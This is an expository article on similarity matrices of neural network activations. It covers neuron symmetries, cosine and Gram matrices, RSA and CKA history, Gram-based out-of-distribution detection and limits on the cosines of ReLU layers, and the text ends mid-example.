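# Similarity matrices of neural network activations

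## Activations and the idea of comparing inputs pairwise

A similarity matrix of neural network activations is a square table that records how similar a network's internal responses are for every pair of inputs in a chosen set. For 1,000 photographs, the table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and the entry in row 3, column 17 is the similarity between the responses to photographs 3 and 17. Researchers use these tables to find which inputs a network responds to similarly, and to compare two networks, or a network and a brain, whose internal parts do not correspond one to one.

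### Layers, neurons and the activation matrix

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list for the next layer. A neuron is one position in the new list. In a simple layer, each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function σ to the sum. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases.

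A neuron's activation is the number it produces for one input, and the activations of all the neurons in a layer form that input's activation vector. Stacking these vectors for n inputs and p neurons gives the n × p activation matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) also starts from this matrix.

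For example, a layer with two neurons might produce the activations (3, 4) for a photograph of a cat, (4, 3) for a dog and (10, 0) for a truck. X then has three rows and two columns. A ReLU outputs zero, as in the truck's row, when the weighted sum is zero or negative.

### Why neurons in two networks do not correspond

Suppose somebody trains a second network on the same photographs and wants to know whether it has learned the same thing. The obvious move is to compare the two activation matrices column by column, first neuron with first neuron and so on. This almost never works, because nothing in a network fixes the order of its neurons. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) spells out, a layer together with the weights that follow it computes a sum over neurons,

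Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ and bⱼ are neuron j's incoming weights and bias and aⱼ its outgoing weights. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Anyone can shuffle the neurons, carry their weights along with them, and get a network with exactly the same output for every input. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of 96 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁰ possible orderings, and the random starting weights decide which one a training run ends up with.

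If we swap the two neurons in the example, the first neuron's activations for cat, dog and truck change from 3, 4 and 10 to 4, 3 and 0. Compared neuron by neuron, the two networks look like opposites, even though they compute the same function.

If two networks differed only in the order of their neurons, one could search for the reordering that best matches them. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Convergent Learning* with four image classifiers that had the same architecture but different random starting weights. All four reached an accuracy between 58.6% and 58.9%. For each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in another whose activations correlated with it most strongly over a large set of images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst around 0.3. The average match was poorest in the fourth layer. So only some neurons had a close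 match in the other network. They suggested that one network might, for example, spread its information about faces over six neurons while another uses five, which leaves the sixth without a partner.

The same effect is clearer in much smaller models. In an experiment from *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), pairs of toy models had to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, so each neuron had to represent several features. The two models in a pair differed only in their starting weights. They shared many features but distributed them differently over their neurons, and almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other model.

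Reordering also cannot undo a rotation. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every block of layers takes its input from one shared vector x, the residual stream, and adds its result back to that vector. Write a block as F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), and let Q be a rotation, meaning a matrix with QᵀQ = I. Now replace x by Qx everywhere, W_in by W_in Qᵀ and W_out by Q W_out. The new block computes

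Q W_out σ(W_in QᵀQ x) = Q F(x),

which is the old result, rotated. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rotation cancels before the nonlinear function comes into play, so it does not matter that σ acts on each number separately. Between blocks, many transformers divide the vector by its length, and *QuaRot* (2024) notes that a rotation leaves the length alone. The trick does require the same Q in the first step that turns words into vectors, in all layers and in the output step, a condition that *ARO* (2026) states explicitly. Given that, every neuron in the residual stream can change its activations completely while the model's output stays exactly as it was.

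For a layer that ends in a ReLU, an arbitrary rotation is not an exact symmetry of this kind, because it can make activations negative, and a ReLU's output is never negative. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) still argue for ignoring rotations there. The usual random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction in activation space, so training on rotated activations leads to the same distribution of outcomes as training on the originals.

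In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured how arbitrary the neurons of 12 real language models are. They compared a small model, Pythia-160M, with the others on 627 sentences, pairing each neuron with its best match on some of the sentences and scoring the pair on the rest. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell only to 0.25 after a random rotation of one model's activations. This small drop appeared in all 12 pairs, so it is probably real. Two copies of Pythia-160M with different starting weights matched only slightly better, at 0.30. De Varda's team calls the neurons "partially canonical" and points out that any method unaffected by rotation misses this part of the agreement between models. That loss seems modest for language models. It may be larger for vision networks, whose neurons, according to earlier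 work the paper cites, come much closer to the best match that any rotation could achieve.

Layers also differ in width. The classifiers that Li and colleagues trained have 96 neurons (strictly, channels) in the first layer, 256 in the next and 4,096 in some later ones. Even within one network, the neurons in a layer of 96 can't be matched one-to-one with those in a layer of 4,096.

### Dot products, angles and the table of pairs

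Comparing inputs instead of neurons avoids this problem. Within a single network, the activation vectors for the cat and the dog cover the same neurons in the same order, so the two vectors can be compared directly.

The simplest measure is the dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. For cat and dog this gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, so the cat vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, the dog vector also 5, and the truck vector 10. The dot product mixes length with direction, since it equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Cat and truck have a dot product of 30, more than cat and dog, purely because the truck vector is long. Dividing by both lengths removes this effect and leaves the cosine:

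- cat and dog: 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees
- cat and truck: 30 / (5 × 10) = 0.60, about 53 degrees
- dog and truck: 40 / (5 × 10) = 0.80, about 37 degrees

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means that they are perpendicular, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. By this measure, the cat is closer to the dog than to the truck.

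Matrix notation collects all the dot products at once as K = XXᵀ. An n × p table times a p × n table gives an n × n table, so the number of neurons drops out of the result's shape. Rotations drop out too, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, and a reordering of neurons is a special case of such a Q. The following four layers have quite different activations:

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
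| Original | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (10, 0) |
| Neurons swapped | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | (0, 10) |
| Rotated by 53 degrees | (−1.4, 4.8) | (0, 5) | (6, 8) |
| First neuron split into two | (1.8, 2.4, 4) | (2.4, 3.2, 3) | (6, 8, 0) |

All of them give the dot products 24, 30 and 40, and therefore the same cosines. If two networks receive the same n inputs in the same order, each yields an n × n table, and the entry for cat and dog is in the same cell of both tables.

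However, two networks that compute exactly the same function can have different similarity matrices. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles the neuron's activations but leaves the network's output unchanged. Doing this to the first neuron of the original layer changes the cat's activations to (6, 4) and the truck's to (20, 0), which raises their cosine from 0.60 to 0.83.

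Some earlier methods ignored every invertible linear change to the activations, including rotation and the rescaling of single neurons, on the grounds that the next layer's weights could always undo such a change. Kornblith and colleagues showed that these methods cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs and whose activation vectors are linearly independent. For any two such layers of the same width, some invertible linear map turns one activation matrix into the other, so the methods must give both layers the same score. They also observed that networks with different starting weights tend to develop the same few directions of large variation, so the relative scale of directions seems to carry information worth keeping. Most work with similarity matrices follows them and ignores rotation and overall scale, but not the scale of individual neurons.

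### Where the idea came from

The idea of comparing inputs pairwise is older than its use on artificial networks. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed looking for a match between the similarities among objects and the similarities among their mental representations. The mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light. Shimon Edelman built a theory of visual shape recognition on this principle in 1998. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a 2023 review by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, follows this line of work from cognitive science into neuroscience and machine learning.

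The use of pairwise comparison on neural networks began with a dispute in philosophy. Paul Churchland had proposed that the meaning of a concept is its position in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could tell when two networks have the same space, since the networks may differ in the number of neurons and in what each neuron stands for. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) answered that one can compare two networks without matching their neurons, by computing the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each network and correlating the two lists of distances.

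Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Networks with three to ten neurons in the middle layer all learned the task, and the distances between their activations agreed closely across sizes, with a mean correlation of 0.934. The correlation with distances between the raw inputs was only 0.232, so the networks had not simply copied their input. Some of the agreement probably comes from the task itself, since any network that separates five colours will put samples of the same colour close together and samples of different colours far apart. Between networks that received the colours in two very different encodings, the correlation in this experiment was only about 0.3, which they attributed mostly to shorter training. They published a longer version of the argument in 2000.

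Neuroscientists had a worse version of the same problem, because a brain scanner's measurement points don't naturally correspond to the neurons of a computer model. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing tables of dissimilarities between stimuli instead of comparing the activity patterns directly, a method now known as RSA. According to a page by the Cambridge brain research unit MRC CBU, an entry in such a table can be 1 minus the correlation between two response patterns, which is 0 for a perfect correlation, 1 for no correlation and 2 for exactly opposite patterns. These tables can then be compared between two people, a human and a monkey, or a brain region and a model.

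The approach caught on in machine learning around 2019, when Kornblith and colleagues introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how well two such tables agree, to compare layers and networks. They named Edelman, Laakso and Cottrell, and RSA among their sources.

### Reading one matrix and comparing two

Researchers use similarity matrices for two different purposes. One is to see which inputs a layer places close together and what groups they form, which they do by reading a single matrix. An early example is the analysis of NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English text. Laakso and Cottrell recount that its builders, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, clustered the activation vectors of its middle layer and found the hard "c" next to the "k", with consonants in one large group and vowels in another. Reading a single matrix requires only one network,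 and the result depends on what counts as a high similarity in that layer.

The other use is to compare two matrices over the same inputs and measure their agreement with a single number. The individual entries matter less than whether they rise and fall together, and the difficulty is knowing what score two unrelated networks would get. Laakso and Cottrell moved from the first use to the second in their colour experiments. One can draw a cluster tree for each of two networks and judge by eye that the trees look alike, but they knew of no accepted way to measure that similarity, so they correlated the distances instead.

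## Computing the matrix from activations

Researchers start with the same calculation whether they want to interpret one similarity matrix or compare two. It takes a few lines of code, and most of the decisions come before it, when they choose the inputs and the activations to record.

### Choosing inputs and activations

The inputs determine which contrasts the matrix can show. A thousand photographs of dogs may reveal how a layer separates breeds, but not whether it separates dogs from trucks. The matrix also depends on the layer and on where within it the activations are recorded. After a ReLU, for example, no activation is negative, so all cosine similarities lie between 0 and 1.

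Many layers produce more than one vector per input. A convolutional layer, the standard kind in image networks, applies each of its filters at every position of the image, so 64 filters at 56 × 56 positions give 200,704 numbers. Klabunde and colleagues suggest flattening these numbers into one long row. This preserves position, so a photograph of a cat can have a low cosine with the same photograph shifted to the left. Averaging each filter's output over all positions instead gives a row of only 64 numbers, which is much less sensitive to shifts but also loses the information about how the image is arranged.

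A language model produces one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word). To represent a text with one vector, the usual choices are the last token's vector and the average over all tokens. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's activations can depend on the entire text. The first token's activations depend only on that token, so texts that all begin with "The" would have cosines of exactly 1 at that position. An average uses every token, but a few tokens with very large activations can dominate it. Averages can also be weighted. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), a study of text encoders, averages sentence vectors with larger weights for sentences closer to the mean.

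### From X to S

Once the activations are in X, with one row per input, two steps remain:

1. Divide each row by its own length, so that every input's vector has length one. Call the result X̂.
2. Multiply X̂ by its transpose: S = X̂X̂ᵀ.

The entry for inputs i and j is then Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖), the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors.

Suppose three inputs A, B and C have the activations (3, 4, 0), (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4). All three have length 5, so the normalised rows are (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the normalised rows for A and B is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Only the second neuron is active for both A and C, so their dot product is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The same neuron is the only one active for both B and C, and their dot product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

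| S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.96 | 1 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.36 | 1 |

Normalising takes a number of operations proportional to np, which is negligible next to the product. The product takes about n²p multiplications, or half that if the program uses the fact that Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ. For 10,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons this comes to roughly 4 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which a modern graphics processor handles easily. Memory becomes the limit sooner, because S has n² entries however narrow the layer is. At four bytes per entry, 10,000 inputs need 400 megabytes and a million inputs need 4 terabytes. At that size it is better to compute S in blocks of rows and keep only what the analysis needs, for example each input's ten nearest neighbours.

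A ReLU layer produces an all-zero row whenever an input activates none of its neurons. A zero vector has no direction, so its cosine similarity is undefined, and dividing the row by its length means dividing zero by zero. The cleanest solution is to drop the input and report how many inputs were dropped. In a comparison of two networks, the input has to be dropped from both matrices so that their cells still correspond. Some software instead adds a tiny constant to the length or replaces very small lengths with 1. This avoids the error but leaves a row of zeros in S, including a zero on the diagonal. Rows that are almost zero are also worth checking. The vector (0.001, 0, 0) has a cosine of 1 with (1000, 0, 0), although its single nonzero activation may be little more than noise.

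### Properties of S

S is symmetric because xᵢ·xⱼ = xⱼ·xᵢ. Its diagonal entries are all 1 because the dot product of a unit vector with itself is 1.

It is also positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀSv is never negative for any list v of n numbers. This follows directly from the construction:

vᵀSv = vᵀX̂X̂ᵀv = ‖X̂ᵀv‖² ≥ 0.

The entries therefore constrain one another. If one input has a cosine of 0.9 with each of two others, both lie about 26 degrees from it, so they are at most about 52 degrees apart and their cosine with each other is at least 0.62. No network can produce a matrix with 0.9, 0.9 and 0 in those cells. Conversely, every symmetric positive semidefinite matrix with ones on its diagonal is the cosine matrix of some set of unit vectors. The matrix determines those vectors up to rotation and reflection, so S preserves everything about the normalised activations except their orientation.

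The range of the entries follows from the same inequality. If v has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, then vᵀSv = 2 − 2Sᵢⱼ, so Sᵢⱼ is at most 1. With two ones instead, vᵀSv = 2 + 2Sᵢⱼ, so Sᵢⱼ is at least −1. The expression 2 − 2Sᵢⱼ is also the squared distance between the two normalised vectors:

‖x̂ᵢ − x̂ⱼ‖² = 1 + 1 − 2Sᵢⱼ = 2(1 − Sᵢⱼ).

In the example, the squared distances are 0.08 for A and B, 1.04 for A and C, and 1.28 for B and C. After normalisation, a higher cosine always means a smaller distance, so the two measures rank each input's neighbours in the same order.

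S has the same rank, or number of linearly independent rows, as X̂, so its rank is at most the smaller of n and p. If 1,000 photographs pass through a layer of 96 neurons, S has a million entries but a rank of at most 96.

### What changes S and what does not

Rotating the activations or reordering the neurons changes neither S nor the raw Gram matrix K = XXᵀ. Multiplying one input's activations by a positive number changes K but not S, because dividing by length cancels the factor. For example, doubling A to (6, 8, 0) raises its dot product with B from 24 to 48 but leaves their cosine at 0.96.

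Rescaling one neuron does change S, as the doubled neuron in the cat, dog and truck example showed, and it can raise or lower the cosines. If the third neuron's activations grow tenfold, C becomes (0, 3, 40) and its cosines with A and B fall from 0.48 and 0.36 to 0.06 and 0.04. If the second neuron's activations grow tenfold instead, all three vectors turn towards that neuron's axis, and the cosines between them become 0.998, 0.988 and 0.983.

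Adding the same vector to every row also changes S. Klabunde and colleagues note that this shift preserves the distances between inputs but not the angles. Centring, which subtracts each neuron's mean over the inputs, can therefore change a cosine matrix a great deal.

| Change to the activations | Raw Gram matrix K | Cosine matrix S | Distances between raw rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reorder neurons | same | same | same |
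| Multiply everything by c > 0 | multiplied by c² | same | multiplied by c |
| Multiply one input by c > 0 | changes | same | changes |
| Multiply one neuron by c > 0 | changes | changes | changes |
| Add one vector to every input | changes | changes | same |

### Raw Gram, RBF and dissimilarity matrices

The simplest alternative to S is K itself, without the normalisation. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of why online reinforcement learning makes models forget less, computes K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ from unnormalised activations, centres them and then compares them. Inputs with long activation vectors count for more in K. This is useful if length carries information, such as how strongly a layer responds to an input, but a problem if a few outliers dominate the matrix.

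The RBF kernel (short for radial basis function) turns distances into similarities:

exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

The RBF similarity is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. For normalised rows the formula becomes exp(−(1 − Sᵢⱼ)/σ²), so the pairs have the same ranking as in S and only the spacing changes. With σ = 1, the three cosines in the example become 0.96, 0.59 and 0.53. With σ = 0.2 they become 0.37, 0.000002 and 0.0000001, so all but the closest pair are nearly 0. A small bandwidth restricts the comparison to near neighbours. For raw activations, a common choice for σ is the median distance between inputs, or a fraction of it, which makes the result independent of the activations' overall scale.

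RSA instead uses dissimilarity matrices, such as 1 − S, which contains the same information as S. However, 1 − S is not a true distance because it can violate the triangle inequality. For example, two vectors at a right angle have a dissimilarity of 1, but each has a dissimilarity of only 0.29 to the vector halfway between them. The square root of 2(1 − S) satisfies the inequality.

RSA more commonly uses 1 minus the correlation, where the correlation is the cosine after subtracting each input's mean activation across neurons. The subtraction has a large effect in a small example. A and B have a correlation of 0.88, close to their cosine, but the correlation is −0.50 for A and C and −0.85 for B and C. The subtraction also removes the direction in which all neurons have equal activations, and a rotation moves that direction. A rotation can therefore change the correlation while leaving the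 cosine the same, and Klabunde and colleagues accordingly list standard RSA as sensitive to rotation.

### Gram matrices between neurons

Multiplying in the other order, XᵀX, gives a p × p table with one row and one column per neuron. Each entry sums the product of two neurons' activations over all inputs, so it is large when the two tend to be strongly active together. For the three example inputs, the entry for neurons 1 and 2 is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 24, and the entry for neurons 1 and 3 is 0 because they are never active together.

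Reordering the inputs leaves this table the same, but rotating the activations changes it. Comparing tables entry by entry therefore makes little sense between networks, because their neurons don't correspond. It works well for comparing two inputs, or two sets of inputs, within one network.

The best-known use is style transfer. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), Gatys, Ecker and Bethge took a convolutional network trained to recognise objects and computed a Gram matrix between its filters for a single image. The positions in the image serve as the inputs, and each entry is the product of two filters' activations, summed over all positions. This sum doesn't depend on the order of the positions, so the matrix captures the texture of a painting but not its layout.

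To repaint a photograph in the style of a painting, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step to reduce two errors. The content error is the squared difference between the new image's activations and the photograph's in one fairly deep layer. The style error is the squared difference between the new image's Gram matrices and the painting's in five layers. When they combined a photograph of a riverfront in Tübingen with van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, the new image kept the houses and took on the painting's swirls. Matching only the early layers' Gram matrices reproduces the painting's small local structures, and adding later layers reproduces larger ones. The matrix entries are raw dot products, without centring or division by length, although Gatys and colleagues call them correlations.

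A few years later, Sastry and Oore used the same matrix to detect unfamiliar inputs. An image classifier assigns one of its known classes to any input, often with high confidence, so a warning is useful when an image belongs to none of them. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019) proposed checking whether an image's Gram matrices are normal for the class that the network predicts. The conference version is *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices* (2020).

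The method runs the training images through the network and records, for each predicted class, the minimum and maximum of every Gram entry in every layer. A new image scores zero for each entry inside the range of its predicted class. An entry outside the range scores its relative excess, so if the range is 10 to 20, an entry of 25 scores (25 − 20)/20 = 0.25. The method adds up the scores within each layer, divides each total by the typical total for familiar images, and sums the results over layers. Sastry and Oore also raised the activations to powers of up to 10 before multiplying them, to give strong activations more weight, and found the higher powers more informative.

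The method detected unfamiliar images better than its competitors in 15 of 24 combinations of network, training set and unfamiliar set, and tied in 6. It needed no examples of unfamiliar images, whereas its two strongest competitors had used some for tuning. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, it caught 96.6% of unfamiliar scene photographs while accepting 95% of the familiar images, compared with 18.8% caught by a simple check of the classifier's confidence. But the method did poorly on unfamiliar images that resemble the training set, such as CIFAR-100 images shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10.

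These results did not carry over to a broader benchmark. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods on common training sets and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. The Gram method scored between 51.7% and 79.7%, below the simple confidence check in all eight comparisons. The choice of test images probably explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues left out two sets of resized images whose obvious artefacts make detection trivial, and those two sets account for half of the original 24 combinations.

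The Gram method came first, however, in *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which tested 22 detectors on 3.1 million images from an industrial sorting machine that photographs falling nuts, grains and debris against a uniform background. Its average AUROC was 95.5%, ahead of a method the same team had developed earlier. The team suggests that controlled images with little variation produce tighter clusters of activations, which favours detectors that use a network's inner layers. Even so, at a setting that accepts 95% of the good items, the Gram method let through 36% of unfamiliar food items and 20% of non-food items, rates the team calls prohibitively high. In one test, with a network trained to sort almonds, 91% of wood pellets passed as almonds.

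The method can also do worse at detecting marks that stand out more. For photographs of metal nuts with an added mark, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 78.2% when the mark's colour resembled the region that the classifier relies on, and 52.5%, close to chance, when it did not. So the Gram method is currently a strong option for uniform industrial images and a weak one for general photographs.

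### Can a cosine be arbitrary?

The normalisation step in computing the matrix between inputs is open to objection. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied recommender systems that learn a vector, or embedding, for each user and item. These systems predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. People often then use cosines between item vectors to find similar items, although training doesn't use cosines.

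A two-dimensional example shows the problem. If two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user has (3, 2), the predictions are 5 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 10 changes the items to (10, 1) and (10, −1) and the user to (0.3, 2). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.98.

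Whether training determines the scale depends on how it penalizes large numbers. If the penalty depends only on the product of the two learned matrices, all such rescalings are equally good solutions. Steck and colleagues show that, when there are as many coordinates as items, one of these solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, so each item is similar only to itself. If the penalty applies to the user and item embeddings separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, which doesn't change the cosines, so they are unique too. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. In their simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, the cosine matrices differed greatly between reasonable rescalings.

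Their proofs cover only linear models. For deep networks they expect similar problems or worse, since different layers may have different penalties. They say the underlying cause is "not cosine similarity itself", and the remedies they list include training with cosines from the start and computing the cosines between the model's predictions instead of its embeddings.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the mathematics but objects to the general warning against cosines. Bouhsine argues that if training forces every item embedding to have length one, the alternative solutions are unavailable, because rescaling a coordinate would push the embeddings off the unit sphere. On the sphere, the squared distance between two embeddings also equals 2(1 − cosine), as derived above.

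His proof has a gap. Scaling the two items above to length one gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first coordinates by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 then gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length one, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.5. The lengths stay the same because both items have the same squared coordinates, so the gain in one coordinate cancels the loss in the other. This cancellation fails with many items in no special arrangement, so his conclusion seems safe for realistic embeddings, but it does not hold universally as he states.

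For similarity matrices, the more important question is when the normalisation happens. Bouhsine argues that "Normalization is not a post-processing step," which contradicts his abstract's claim that the constraint can apply during or after training. Dividing by length at the end can't undo a rescaling that has already changed the directions. He considers models safe if they normalise during training, as the image-and-text model CLIP and many sentence encoders do, but concedes that the layers of ordinary deep networks have the problem.

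S is usually computed from such layers, with the normalisation applied afterwards. The rescaling of a ReLU neuron described earlier is the same freedom in a nonlinear network. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, restricts this freedom in much the same way as separate penalties do in the linear case. The cosines of a trained network are therefore probably less arbitrary than the worst examples suggest, but they still depend on the training recipe as well as on what the network has learned.

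Training on the sphere doesn't make cosines comparable between models either. For the text encoder E5, *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* found that 82.6% of the pairs in a standard set of sentence pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8, and it links these high values to a setting in E5's training. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether an encoder's geometry makes its cosines reliable.

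## Limits on the values when activations are nonnegative

The cosines between cat, dog and truck were all positive, as were those between A, B and C. A layer that ends in a ReLU can never produce a negative cosine, because its activations are nonnegative. Less obviously, nonnegative activations also limit the average of the entries and which combinations of entries can occur in one matrix.

### Single entries

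The numerator of a cosine is a dot product, which adds up one product for each neuron. If no activation is negative, none of these products is negative, so Sᵢⱼ is at least 0. The upper limit of 1 holds for all vectors, as shown earlier. The angle between the activation vectors of two inputs therefore lies between 0 and 90 degrees.

The cosine Sᵢⱼ is 0 exactly when no neuron is active for both inputs, because a sum of nonnegative terms is zero only if every term is zero. With signed vectors, positive and negative products can cancel, so (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0 although both neurons respond to both inputs. The squared distance between the normalised vectors is 2(1 − Sᵢⱼ), so they are identical exactly when Sᵢⱼ = 1. The two inputs then activate the same neurons in the same proportions, and only the overall strength can differ.

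*A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019) describes a training objective that keeps the outputs for similar inputs similar and pushes those for dissimilar inputs towards a right angle, where their similarity is zero. Since the outputs cannot be negative, dissimilar inputs must end up activating separate sets of neurons. In an example with points on two spiral arcs, neighbouring neurons respond to overlapping stretches of the same arc, but no neuron responds to both arcs.

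In a ReLU layer, a cosine similarity of exactly zero requires quite sparse activations. Two inputs that each activate more than half of the neurons must share at least one active neuron, so their cosine similarity is positive.

The same reasoning limits how many inputs can be mutually orthogonal. Each needs at least one active neuron that is inactive for all the others, so a layer with p neurons can have at most p such inputs. If there are exactly p, each activates a single neuron. Signed vectors have the same limit, but more than p of them can avoid positive cosines because their cosines can also be negative. For example, the four two-dimensional vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have pairwise cosines of 0 or −1. With nonnegative activations, any three inputs to a two-neuron layer include a pair with a positive cosine.

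### The average entry

Once there are more inputs than neurons, some cosines have to be positive, and so does their average. The smallest possible average follows in four steps:

1. The entries of a nonnegative vector of length one sum to at least 1. Squaring the sum gives the sum of the squares, which is 1, plus products that are not negative.
2. Add up the n normalised activation vectors and call the result s. By step 1, the entries of s sum to at least n.
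3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared sum of p numbers is at most p times the sum of their squares. So ‖s‖² is at least n²/p.
4. Multiplying out ‖s‖² gives the sum of all the entries of S. The diagonal contributes n, and the other entries contribute n(n − 1)m, where m is their mean.

Together, n + n(n − 1)m ≥ n²/p, and therefore

m ≥ (n − p) / (p(n − 1)).

A layer reaches this minimum if each input activates a single neuron and the inputs are spread evenly over the neurons. With four inputs and two neurons, two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other four a cosine of 0. The mean is 1/3, which matches the formula.

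For signed vectors, step 1 fails, and all that remains is that ‖s‖² cannot be negative. This gives m ≥ −1/(n − 1). Three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, reach the limit with cosines of −0.5. In general the normalised vectors only have to sum to zero, which is possible in a plane for any number of inputs from two upwards. The difference is therefore largest in narrow layers:

| Inputs | Neurons | Lowest mean cosine, signed | Lower bound, nonnegative |
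|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | −0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1,000 | 2 | −0.001 | 0.4995 |
| 1,000 | 96 | −0.001 | 0.0094 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | −0.0001 | 0.00014 |

As the number of inputs grows, the nonnegative bound approaches 1/p. For a layer of 4,096 neurons this is too small to matter, because the derivation allows for the extreme case of one active neuron per input. The bound is larger under the more realistic assumption that every input activates k neurons equally strongly. The entries of each normalised vector then sum to √k, and the same steps give m ≥ (nk/p − 1)/(n − 1), which is about k/p for many inputs. So if each input activates half of the neurons with equal strength, the mean cosine cannot fall much below 0.5, even if the inputs are unrelated. Unequal activations weaken the bound, but it still explains why cosines in real ReLU layers are usually well above zero.

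### Which whole matrices can occur

A ReLU layer's cosine similarity matrix S has ones on the diagonal and all other entries between 0 and 1, but not every matrix like this can come from a ReLU layer. Like every cosine matrix, S must be positive semidefinite. A positive semidefinite matrix with no negative entries is called doubly nonnegative. S must also have the form BBᵀ, where B is the matrix of normalised activations and has no negative entries. A matrix that can be written this way is called completely positive. *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs* (Jacot, Hongler and colleagues, 2022) makes the same observation about the Gram matrices of ReLU layers.

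The difference can be seen geometrically. A cosine matrix fixes its unit vectors up to rotation and reflection, so the question is whether some rotation, perhaps after adding dimensions, brings all the vectors into the region where no coordinate is negative. Any two vectors in that region are at most 90 degrees apart. Conversely, do vectors at most 90 degrees apart always fit into it?

For up to four inputs, every positive semidefinite matrix with nonnegative entries is the matrix of dot products between some set of nonnegative activation vectors. Berman and Levy (2025), in *11 can be reduced to 10*, trace this result to Maxfield and Minc in 1962. For five or more inputs, some of these matrices cannot come from nonnegative activations.

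The standard counterexample has five inputs A to E arranged in a ring. Neighbours have a cosine of a, and all other pairs have a cosine of 0:

| S | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | a | 0 | 0 | a |
| B | a | 1 | a | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | a | 1 | a | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | a | 1 | a |
| E | a | 0 | 0 | a | 1 |

A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite when none of its eigenvalues is negative. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along certain directions. Because every row here is the previous row shifted by one place, the eigenvalues are 1 + 2a cos(72° × k) for k = 0 to 4. The smallest is about 1 − 1.618a, so the matrix is positive semidefinite up to a = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

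Signed vectors can reach this value. An example is five vectors in three dimensions arranged like the ribs of an umbrella, each about 48 degrees from the handle and 72 degrees from the next rib when seen from above. Adjacent ribs then have a cosine of 0.618, and nonadjacent ribs are perpendicular.

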